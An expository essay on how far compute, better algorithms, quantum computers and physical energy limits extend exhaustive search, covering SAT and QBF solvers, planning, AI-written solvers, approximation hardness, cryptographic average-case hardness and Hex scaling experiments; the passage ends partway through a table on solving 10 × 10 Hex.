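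AI systems can already find improvements of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. One stage of the earlier attack tried 256 possible values and looked each one up in a large table. Mythos found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the attack became 200 to 800 times faster. A speedup of that size would let a brute-force search handle eight to ten more variables in the same time. The attack is still impractical because it requires the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice.

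### Better exponents

A lower base c helps far more, because each added variable multiplies the running time by c. Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm lowers c for 3-SAT. It starts by giving the variables random values. As long as some condition fails, it picks one that does and changes one of that condition's three variables at random. After 3n changes without success, it starts again with new random values.

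In a failed condition, at least one of the three variables differs from its value in any given solution, so each change has at least a one in three chance of bringing the values closer to that solution. If j variables start out wrong, the chance of reaching the solution is at least about 1 in 2ʲ. Each variable starts out right half the time, and each wrong one halves the chance of success, so each variable contributes a factor of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. With n variables, an attempt therefore succeeds with a chance of at least about (¾)ⁿ, and the algorithm needs about (4/3)ⁿ attempts instead of the 2ⁿ of brute force. By 2011 other researchers had lowered the base to about 1.31.

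At c = 1.3, a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ steps covers 234 variables, compared with 88 by brute force. If each attempt took 10,000 steps, the budget would still cover 199. Reaching 234 variables by brute force would require about 10⁴⁴ times as much compute. That would take 63 years if compute grew fivefold each year, or 110 years if it grew as fast as sales of new chip capacity. A millionfold increase in compute also adds 53 variables at c = 1.3, compared with 20 by brute force.

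The known savings for QBF are smaller. If the variables alternate between "there exists" and "for all", a program can try each variable's two values in random order, which lets it skip the second more often. Michael Saks and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that this reduces the expected number of combinations to about 1.69ⁿ, and that no method that learns about the formula only by testing combinations can do better. A program can then handle 117 variables in 5 × 10²⁶ steps.

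AI research has also reduced the exponent. In the same post, Anthropic reports an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Mythos found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that two years of expert review had missed. Exploiting it reduced the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, equivalent to 11 years of fivefold annual growth in compute. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The new attack still takes exponential time, and HAWK's designers could restore its security by doubling the key length, though that would remove much of its appeal.

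The largest gain comes from replacing an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. With 5 × 10²⁶ steps, an n³ algorithm can solve instances of size 790 million. Even an n¹⁰ algorithm can reach size 467, twice the limit for a 1.3ⁿ algorithm. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a polynomial-time attack on SIKE, another candidate for quantum-resistant encryption. Earlier attacks took exponential time, but theirs broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on an ordinary processor.

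A better growth rate may, however, help only at sizes that no one will ever use. Compare brute force, which takes 2ⁿ steps, with a method that takes 2 to the power of (log₂ n)³ steps, a formula that grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. At n = 512, brute force takes 2⁵¹² steps and the other method takes 2⁷²⁹, which is far more. The second method becomes faster only near n = 1,000, where both need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and neither can finish.

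On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, which it attributed to an unreleased Claude model, for attacking problems about lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and these problems underlie the encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* explains that the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, if the standards grow in a certain way. But a preliminary assessment by independent cryptographers found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions in use. Anthropic says the method is "dramatically slower" than existing attacks at real key sizes, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The cryptographers expect improvements soon, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic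 Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports, but do not know whether these could ever threaten the actual standards.

AI research can therefore reduce the computation each step takes and, for some problems, lower the exponent. It cannot produce a polynomial-time algorithm where none exists, as is the case for generalized chess and perhaps QBF. AI systems may also have achieved more than is publicly known. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had privately disclosed new weaknesses in present-day encryption. An official said these weaknesses were separate from the lattice work, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The government has not explained how serious they are.

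### Quantum computers

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. A set of n qubits can be in a combination of all 2ⁿ possible strings of bits, and a quantum computer can test all of them in one operation. But reading the result reveals the answer for only one string, chosen at random, as Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) explains. To find the right string, an algorithm must first make it likely to appear.

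Lov Grover found a general way to do this in 1996. In a quantum computer, each candidate has an amplitude, a positive or negative number whose square is the probability of reading that candidate. Grover's algorithm starts with equal amplitudes, then repeatedly reverses the sign of the solution's amplitude and reflects every amplitude about the average. Reversing the sign requires only a test that recognizes a solution.

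With four candidates, each amplitude starts at ½. Reversing the sign of the solution's amplitude gives ½, ½, ½ and −½, which average ¼. Reflecting each amplitude a about this average turns it into 2 × ¼ − a, which gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. Measuring then gives the solution with certainty after one round. With N candidates, each round at first raises the solution's amplitude by about 2/√N, and the algorithm needs about 0.8 × √N rounds.

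For n variables, this is about 2^(n/2) rounds instead of 2ⁿ tests, so the same number of steps covers about twice as many variables. In practice the gain would be smaller, because quantum operations are slow and the rounds must run one after another. A quantum computer that completed a million rounds a second could search about 90 variables in a year, only slightly more than the 88 that Grok 4's training compute would cover by brute force. Making this computer a million times faster would add 40 variables, but running a million of them side by side would add only 20. No such machine exists yet. In his 2026 post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson writes that large quantum computers that correct their own errors are still in the future.

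In the 1990s, Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better than Grover's if it can only test candidates. When an algorithm runs T tests on a problem with no solution, the probabilities of the N candidates add up to 1 in each test, so an average candidate receives a total of only T/N. Making that candidate a solution would change the computer's final state by at most about 2T/√N. If T is much smaller than √N, that change is too small for the computer to detect the solution reliably.

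Quantum computers offer a similar speedup for games. In 2007 Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann found a quantum algorithm that determines the winner of a game with n alternating two-way choices in about 2^(n/2) steps. The random method above takes an ordinary computer about 1.69ⁿ steps, so a quantum computer can handle about one and a half times as many moves in the same number of steps.

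The lower bound does not apply to algorithms that exploit a problem's structure. Peter Shor's factoring algorithm turns factoring into the problem of finding the period of a repeating function, which a quantum computer can do in polynomial time. A newer algorithm, decoded quantum interferometry, finds good solutions to certain optimization problems faster than any known classical method. But in Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Speedup Found for Huge Class of Hard Problems* (2025), the computer scientist Ronald de Wolf warns that a classical algorithm may yet match it.

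PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time. An ordinary program can predict a quantum computer's output by adding up, one at a time, the contributions of the exponentially many paths the computation might take, storing only the running total. A quantum computer could solve QBF efficiently only if quantum computers could solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, which few theorists expect.

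### The energy cost of brute force

Physics limits how much ordinary computing a given amount of energy can power. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B × T × ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

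Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,361 watts per square metre, across a disc of 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres. The total is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules in a year. Dividing by the energy needed to erase one bit gives about 1.9 × 10⁴⁵ erasures, or roughly 2¹⁵⁰. If a computer erased only one bit for each combination it tried, all the sunlight reaching the Earth in a year would supply enough energy for a brute-force search over 150 variables.

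| Growth in steps | Largest known training run (5 × 10²⁶ steps) | World's AI chips for a year (5 × 10²⁹ steps) | A year of the Earth's sunlight (2 × 10⁴⁵ steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 88 | 98 | 150 |
| 1.3ⁿ | 234 | 260 | 397 |
| n¹⁰ | 467 | about 930 | about 34,000 |
| n³ | 790 million | 7.8 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

Capturing the Sun's entire output instead of the small part that reaches the Earth would add 31 variables to the 150. Running the computer at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, would add fewer than seven. Existing chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. According to The Decoder, the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, which works out at roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. This is over 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit, although each operation involves many bits.

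Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer can work without erasing any. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can record each step, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to clear the record without erasing information. Such a reversible computer could in principle use much less energy per step than Landauer's minimum, but only by running slowly, because real devices lose more energy at higher speeds. It would still have to carry out every step, and to try all combinations of 200 variables in a year, it would need to test about 5 × 10⁵² a second.

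## Why solvers often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case

All the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year would power a brute-force search over only about 150 variables. Yet in 2012 the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen reported that an ordinary satisfiability (SAT) solver had solved two far larger formulas. One encoded a problem about truck deliveries and had 926,857 variables and 11.3 million clauses. The other encoded a problem about moving aircraft around an airport and had 417,476 variables and 92.9 million clauses. (A clause is a condition made of variables or their negations joined by "or".)

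Solvers have also succeeded on the travelling salesman problem. Gwern cites exact solutions for instances of up to 85,900 cities. The "cities" in the largest were stops for a laser working on a computer chip, and in 2006 a team including David Applegate and William Cook proved that their tour was the shortest possible. Bellman's method would have needed more than 2⁸⁵⁹⁰⁰ steps. The team instead started with an easier version of the problem, in which the salesman can use fractions of a route. Its solution gives a lower limit on the length of any real tour. They raised this limit by adding rules that every real tour obeys, and split the problem into cases when they ran out of useful rules. The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

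### How a SAT solver avoids most of the search

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which alternates between guessing values and working out their consequences. Take a formula with four clauses:

1. not-r or s
2. not-p or not-s or t
3. not-s or not-t
4. q or r

| Step | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set p to true | Guess |
| 2 | Set q to true | Guess |
| 3 | Set r to true | Guess |
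| 4 | Set s to true | Clause 1 leaves no alternative |
| 5 | Set t to true | Clause 2 leaves no alternative |
| 6 | Stop | Clause 3 fails |

Steps 4 and 5 are unit propagation. When all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. Step 6 is a conflict because clause 3 requires s or t to be false, but both are true.

The solver now looks for the cause and finds that it set t to true only because p and s were true. Clauses 2 and 3 together therefore imply that p and s cannot both be true. The solver adds this as a new clause, "not-p or not-s", which holds whatever values the other variables have.

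The CDCL solver then backjumps to just after step 1, the earliest point at which the new clause forces a value. This discards the guess about q, which had nothing to do with the conflict, whereas an older solver would undo only the latest guess, r. With p true, the new clause makes s false, clause 1 makes r false, and clause 4 makes q true. All four clauses now hold, and t can take either value.

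Jumping over one irrelevant guess saves little. But if fifty irrelevant guesses stood between p and r, the older solver could repeat the same conflict for many of the 2⁵⁰ combinations of those guesses, whereas the learned clause rules out all of them at once. Solvers also favour variables that appeared in recent conflicts, restart often while keeping what they have learned, and delete learned clauses that seem useless. If a conflict arises when no guesses are in place, the formula has no solution, and another program can check the sequence of learned clauses as a proof.

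### What makes large formulas easy

Solvers can still take exponential time in the worst case. They often succeed on formulas from engineering because the variables tend to form clusters, with many clauses connecting variables in the same cluster and few connecting different clusters. A solver can therefore learn most of what matters about one cluster without considering the rest of the formula.

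In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman described another kind of structure, a set of variables called a backdoor. Once these variables have suitable values, simple deduction settles all the others. One logistics formula had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of only 12. Those 12 variables have 4,096 combinations of values, though a solver starts without a list of them.

These ideas explain some successes after the fact but rarely predict how long a new formula will take to solve. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, acknowledge that theorists still do not understand well why solvers perform as they do in practice. The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty, since some formulas with a few hundred variables are harder than Rintanen's.

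### Small formulas that defeat solvers

The pigeonhole formula states that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing a hole. It has 420 variables, one for each pair of pigeon and hole, and 4,221 clauses. Counting the pigeons and holes shows that the formula is false, but a CDCL solver does not count. It derives each new clause by resolution, the step that combined clauses 2 and 3 above. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of any resolution proof that the formula is false grows exponentially with the number of holes, so a solver that reasons only by resolution takes exponential time whatever guesses it makes.

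Parity conditions, which say that an odd (or even) number of certain variables are true, cause the same kind of trouble. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, note that CDCL can need exponentially long proofs for such conditions, while Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for systems of linear equations, handles them in polynomial time. Fichte and his co-authors ran a modern solver on 241 formulas from a 1992–93 competition. It solved nearly all of them in under a second each, but five formulas about learning a hidden parity rule remained unsolved after 15 minutes. The rule involves 32 bits, so a program written for the original problem could try all 4 billion possibilities in a few minutes.

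Random formulas have no such hidden shortcut, as far as anyone knows. If each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, most large formulas are satisfiable below about 4.27 clauses per variable and most are unsatisfiable above it. The hardest ones lie near this threshold. In 1997 Bart Selman, Henry Kautz and David McAllester challenged researchers to prove that such a formula with just 700 variables was unsatisfiable, which no one did until 2001. Finding solutions is easier than proving there are none. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a method from statistical physics that found solutions to random formulas with a million variables at about 4.2 clauses per variable.

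Cryptographers create hard formulas on purpose. A programmer can translate the multiplication of two numbers into clauses and then fix the product, so that a SAT solver must find the factors. The formula has a lot of structure, but general solvers make little use of it and get stuck on numbers that dedicated programs factor in seconds. Those dedicated programs also fail when the numbers are a few times longer.

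### Planning, where plans can be exponentially long

In classical planning, a state is a list of facts that are true or false, such as "package 3 is in truck 2". Each action has preconditions and changes certain facts. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to a goal is PSPACE-complete.

A program can decide whether a plan exists using only polynomial memory, even when the plan is too long to write down. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs, for example, needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves, although a planner can describe its rules and state with a few thousand facts. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, so a plan never needs more than 2ⁿ actions. The program tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks whether a plan half as long leads there, and another from there to the goal. It splits each half in the same way. After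 n splits, each part is at most one action long. At any moment the program stores about n halfway states of n bits each, or n² bits, though it may run for an enormous time.

Most useful plans are short. If a plan may have at most, say, n² actions, it is a short proof that the goal is reachable, and the problem falls from PSPACE to NP. A programmer can then translate the problem into a SAT formula, with a variable for every fact and every action at each step, and clauses that connect each step to the next. The solver tries plans of one step, then two, and so on. The first satisfiable formula gives a plan with the fewest steps.

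How a planning problem is translated into a formula matters as much as the solver. According to Rintanen's *Planning as Satisfiability*, the size of the formula grows in proportion to the size of the planning problem in the best translations, but grew with its square in those of the 1990s. *Dsat* (2026) tests solvers on blocks world, in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks. Formulas for 7 blocks had 315 variables and 9,653 clauses on average, and those for 23 blocks had 3,552 variables and 663,693 clauses. When "at most one of these is true" was written in the simplest way, the well-known solver CaDiCaL timed out on most problems with only 7 or 8 blocks. The formulas in *Dsat* have far fewer variables than Rintanen's.

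A planning task can also encode a hard logic problem. *The FF Planning System* (2011) describes a planner that searches directly through states and performs well on standard benchmarks. Its developers also tested it on tasks that encoded random formulas of 5 to 30 variables near the threshold. It solved the small ones but only two of the bigger ones. Finding any plan for these tasks was NP-hard, whereas in most benchmark domains some plan is easy to find, even if the shortest is not.

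A solver that tries longer and longer plans can't prove that no plan exists until it reaches lengths near 2ⁿ. Hardware engineers face the same difficulty when they try to prove that a chip can never enter a faulty state, a problem that is also PSPACE-complete. Many of them use IC3, which *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) lists among the verification engines that depend on SAT solvers. IC3 looks for a set of states that includes the starting state, excludes every faulty state, and can't be left once the chip is in it. The solver can check such a set by considering one step at a time, and the resulting proof covers runs of any length. For some chips, no suitable set has a short description, and IC3 can then take exponential time.

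### Solvers for quantified formulas

Planners and chip designers often handle PSPACE problems by reducing them to problems in NP. A solver for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) must deal directly with the alternation between "there exists" and "for all".

One approach uses two SAT solvers as opponents. The three-variable example from earlier was "there exists x such that for all y there exists z such that x or y is true, and z equals y". The first solver proposes x = false. The second looks for a reply that defeats this and finds y = false. The first solver adds that reply to its list and searches for an x that no reply on the list defeats, which gives x = true. The second solver finds no reply to this, so the formula is true. The program needed only one of the two values of y to find the right move. On a formula with 50 "for all" variables, the program may need a few dozen replies instead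 of 2⁵⁰, but in bad cases it needs exponentially many.

Other QBF solvers extend clause learning instead, and each approach has its own weak points. For example, the claim that x₁ to xₙ can be set so that their parity differs from every value of z is false, because the Falsifier can set z equal to the parity. In 2015 Olaf Beyersdorff, Leroy Chew and Mikoláš Janota proved that the basic form of resolution for QBF needs exponentially long proofs to refute this claim. Any short proof would yield a small circuit of fixed depth that computes the Falsifier's move, and no such circuit can compute parity. But a solver that writes out both cases of z can refute the claim with a short proof.

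QBF solvers are less mature than SAT solvers, although they have had their own competitions since the early 2000s. Their answers are also harder to check. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* requires every main-track solver to supply evidence for both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers, but the evidence that a QBF is true is a whole winning strategy.

### Faster computers and better solvers

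SAT solving has improved through both faster hardware and better algorithms. Fichte and his co-authors separated these effects by running three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. They used 200 formulas and allowed 15 minutes for each.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
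| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The old solvers solved an average of 53 formulas on the old machine. New hardware alone raised this to 80, new solvers alone to 94, and both together to 191. When the researchers instead counted every formula that at least one solver in a group could solve, old solvers on the new machine and new solvers on the old machine both reached 124. The exact numbers depend on the choice of formulas, and the researchers chose a set that was neither too easy for new solvers nor too hard for old ones.

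They also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, so the effect of clause learning is easier to see. His basic solver without clause learning solved 4 formulas on the 2019 computer, and his CDCL solver solved 98. The CDCL solver solved 31 even on the 1999 computer.

Extra processors bring smaller gains. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a German research group that competes in these contests, gives the results of the 2026 SAT Competition. The winner on a single processor core solved 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The winner on 32 cores solved 300 with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and the same program on 800 cores solved 301 with a limit of 200 seconds each. The 800-core run had up to five times as much processor time per formula as the 32-core run and solved one more. Its time limit was one-fifth as long, though, which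 matters to an engineer waiting for an answer.

### Solvers written by AI

Developers have recently used language models to rewrite the solvers themselves. Early systems changed only parts of a solver, such as the rule for choosing the next variable. Sheng and Huang (2025) report in *SolSearch* that model-written strategies improved the score of Z3, a widely used solver, by 11 per cent. AutoSAT, a project by Sun and colleagues, beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas and the leading solver Kissat on 4.

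Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let AI agents edit whole solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, began with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 rounds, the agents proposed changes, and the system rejected any version that gave a wrong answer or an invalid proof, then measured the rest on 400 formulas. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. On the 2025 competition's formulas, which the agents had not seen, the three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344, while the official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 in the same tests. The best version therefore solved about 4 per cent more than the winner. Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winner as designed by humans, but according to Green and her co-authors, its developers had also used a language model to optimize it.

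Green, Le Goues and Brown gave up generality instead. They asked an AI agent to write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas with a common origin. Writing a solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. They tested each one on unseen formulas against whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on that family's training formulas. The new solvers did better on 121 families. Their average score was 12 times better, or 5 times better including the time needed to check their proofs. The score counts an unsolved formula as twice the time limit, so these figures reflect both faster solving and more formulas solved.

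Results varied widely around the averages. On one family about parity, the score improved about 323,000-fold. On another, a 917-fold improvement became a loss once checking was included, because the agent's solver produced proofs that were quick to write but slow to verify. According to Green and colleagues, the agents recognized what a formula was about and applied a known method rather than inventing new algorithms. One solver identified formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and refuted them by counting rows, which avoids the exponential proofs that pigeonhole formulas force on CDCL. General solvers usually do better with compact translations, but on one benchmark the agents' fastest solver came from the plainest and longest translation, perhaps because it made the original problem easier to recognize.

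A fivefold speedup would let a brute-force search handle only about two more variables. Replacing exponential search with counting helps much more, but only for formulas with the right structure. The specialized solvers also lose some of their advantage outside the benchmark. On new tasks in five real software systems, they beat the existing tools in two.

According to the paper, a solver built from over a hundred early specialists "won the SAT track" of the 2026 competition. This cannot mean first place overall in the main track, because both the paper and SAtRes list the program satsuma-iter+kissat as that winner. The competition also put AI-generated solvers in separate categories and excluded them from the regular prizes.

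Agents have also been useful for related tools. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a solver for satisfiability modulo theories, which extends SAT with theories such as arithmetic. The solver handled nearly as many benchmarks as established solvers, though only for a single theory. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), a model writes the rule that tells a planner which states to explore first. A bad rule can slow the planner down, but it can't make the planner accept an invalid plan. That safeguard is missing when a language model writes the plan itself.

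### Approximate answers and their limits

People who cannot find the best solution can often accept a nearly optimal one. Gwern notes that by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. In blocks world, where a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but the robot can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the required stacks. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move it at least once, so the plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

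For many problems, however, finding a good approximation is also NP-hard. Suppose that roads join some pairs of n towns, and the question is whether a round trip along these roads can visit each town exactly once. This problem is NP-complete. It becomes a travelling salesman problem if a journey between joined towns costs 1 and any other journey costs 1,000 × n. If the round trip exists, the cheapest tour costs n. If not, every tour costs more than 1,000 × n. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the cheapest tour would therefore solve the original problem, and the same argument works for any other factor.

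The argument depends on allowing a direct journey to cost far more than a detour. With real distances, a direct journey is never longer than a detour, and a polynomial-time algorithm from 1976 always finds a tour at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. For points on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that polynomial-time algorithms can get within any fixed percentage of the shortest tour.

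Some limits on approximation are known exactly. If every clause of a formula contains three different variables, random values satisfy each clause with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations makes it fail. Random guessing therefore satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above that is NP-hard, even for formulas that are fully satisfiable. In 1993 Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor considered a game in which the Verifier tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible and the Falsifier as few. They proved that even estimating the result to within a certain fixed percentage is PSPACE-hard.

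These are also worst-case results, so a heuristic may still do well on most instances that occur in practice. The makers of the World Tour also calculated a lower bound on the length of any tour for that instance, which limits how much longer theirs can be than the shortest one.

### Cryptography and average-case hardness

A cipher is useless if most of its keys are easy to find, even if a few are very hard. Cryptographers therefore need problems that are hard on average, and NP-hardness does not guarantee that. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the NP-complete problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The public key is the list, each bit of the message determines whether one of the numbers is included, and the encrypted message is the sum of the included numbers. But to let the recipient decrypt the message, Merkle and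 Hellman had to start with a list that makes the problem easy, in which each number exceeds the sum of all those before it, and then disguise it. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time way to undo the disguise.

For some problems, typical instances are provably about as hard as the worst ones. One example is the discrete logarithm problem, which many cryptographic systems rely on. The task is to find x given g, a prime p and the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. An algorithm that works for only 1 per cent of possible values can be used to solve the problem for any value. Multiplying a difficult value by gʳ for a random r gives a random value whose logarithm is x + r. If the algorithm solves this, subtracting r gives x. If not, one picks another r, and about a hundred attempts are enough on average. However, no one has proved that the worst case is hard, and the problem is probably not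 NP-hard.

No one knows a similar reduction for an NP-complete problem. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed in 2006 that if a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP is true, the simplest kind of reduction, which picks all its random instances in advance, cannot exist. So it is possible that P differs from NP but typical instances of every problem in NP are easy, in which case almost all modern cryptography would fail.

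For PSPACE, by contrast, Trevisan and Salil Vadhan constructed a problem that is hard on average if any problem in PSPACE is hard for randomized polynomial-time algorithms. They used the fact that a quantified formula can be turned into a polynomial, as in Shamir's interactive proof, whose value at a particular point is the answer. To find that value, one can draw a random line through the point, compute the polynomial at a few other points on the line, and work back from those. Each of these other points is random on its own, so an algorithm that succeeds on nearly all random points can also be used to find the answer at the hardest one. The constructed problem's instances are random points in an algebraic space, and we can learn little from them about how hard a typical delivery plan is.

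## Experiments with board games: playing well and proving the result

Researchers can use Hex, which Stefan Reisch proved PSPACE-complete in 1981, to study how the compute a hard problem takes grows with its size, because they can enlarge the board one row at a time without changing the rules. At each size, they can measure how much compute a program needs to play well and how much it needs to prove who wins. As the board gets larger, the compute needed for a proof grows far faster than the compute needed to play well.

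### How much compute good Hex play takes

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns only from games against itself. For each position, the network estimates who will win and which moves are promising. A tree search then tries some of these moves and the replies to them, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the games' winners, which makes the next search stronger. Jones's searches covered 64 positions per move.

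Jones varied the networks' width, depth and length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots. Training took about 500 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), and evaluation took another 100. He made the snapshots play each other, with 1,024 games per pair, and turned the results into Elo ratings. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win, and a 400-point lead gives the stronger player ten-to-one odds. Jones gave a rating of zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so a rating of −500 means 500 points short of perfect play.

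Between random and perfect play, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points, enough to win about 95 per cent of games against the weaker version. Each row added to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones also reports that the compute needed to do any better than random play quadrupled with each row, although his fitted curve implies a factor closer to two.

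In Hex, a player with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that the same odds arise if each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. With two draws against one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two draws wins two-thirds of the time. Extra compute might therefore help by giving a player more strategies to choose from, but Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

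Compute used during play can also replace compute used in training. On the 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same rating. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of someone who has spent £1 million on training and £1 on play. Raising the £1 to £15 improves the result as much as raising the £1 million to £10 million. If the £1 pays for a single game, the extra training becomes cheaper after about 640,000 games. Jones suggests that search is so effective because it has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

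Search has a large effect in chess too. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs. Measured against fixed versions of the chess program Stockfish, the network had a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. That is an average gain of roughly 320 points for each tenfold increase in search.

### From 9 × 9 to 19 × 19

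Jones's results suggest how much compute a 19 × 19 board might take, though this extrapolation goes far beyond his data. He stopped his 9 × 9 training runs at 10¹⁷ operations. If each added row still multiplied the compute required by seven, ten more rows would multiply it by 7¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10⁸. The total would be about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 6 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

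This growth is exponential, but its base is small. A 19 × 19 board has 280 more cells than a 9 × 9 board, so the compute rises by about 7 per cent per added cell, compared with a doubling per added variable in brute-force search. Exponential growth can therefore be manageable at the sizes people care about, though the compute required must eventually exceed what is available.

A small error in the growth factor becomes a large one over ten rows. Elo ratings can mislead if player A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. To check for this, Jones also rated every network by its games against a single top network. The curve he fitted to those results implies growth of nearly tenfold per row. At that rate, the 19 × 19 board would take about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the largest known training run. Jones found that curves fitted to small boards predicted results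 on larger ones well, which supports extrapolating by a row or two. But he tested only seven board sizes, and the growth factor might rise on larger boards.

Nobody could check whether a 19 × 19 network played perfectly either, because no perfect opponent exists at that size. Even at 9 × 9, the evidence isn't a proof. Jones's best networks did about as well as MoHex over 128 games, but a perfect player in a lost position may choose any move, including one that is easy to answer, so another opponent might find positions that the networks misplay. Jones's games also all started from an empty board, whereas Reisch's theorem covers arbitrary positions, many of which would never arise between good players. A network could therefore win every game in which it moved first and still be unable to identify the winner of every position.

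### When larger networks play worse

More compute does not make AlphaZero stronger in every game. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) compared networks of different sizes in four games. In Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row, playing strength followed a power law, so multiplying the network's size by ten always improved its odds of winning by about the same factor. In checkers and the African game Oware, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. These peaks were not perfect play, because Oware networks trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

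Neumann and Gros attribute this to how often positions occur in training. A few opening positions appear in game after game, while most later positions are rare. The networks evaluate the frequent opening positions most accurately, although they are the hardest to evaluate with a conventional search because so much of the game is still to come. In Oware and checkers, however, many games reach the same few endings, so the endings also become frequent. The larger networks got better at these endings and worse at early positions that matter more for winning. Jones had already warned that the smooth improvement he saw might be specific to Hex.

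### Proving who wins at Hex

*Solving 10x10 Hex* (Pawlewicz and Hayward, 2013) describes a program that proved the first player wins by opening in the centre of a 10 × 10 Hex board. The program ran for almost 64 days on 24 processor threads.

| Board | Possible positions | Solver calls to prove that the centre opening wins | Training operations for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 68 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
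| 8 × 8 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 19,554 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
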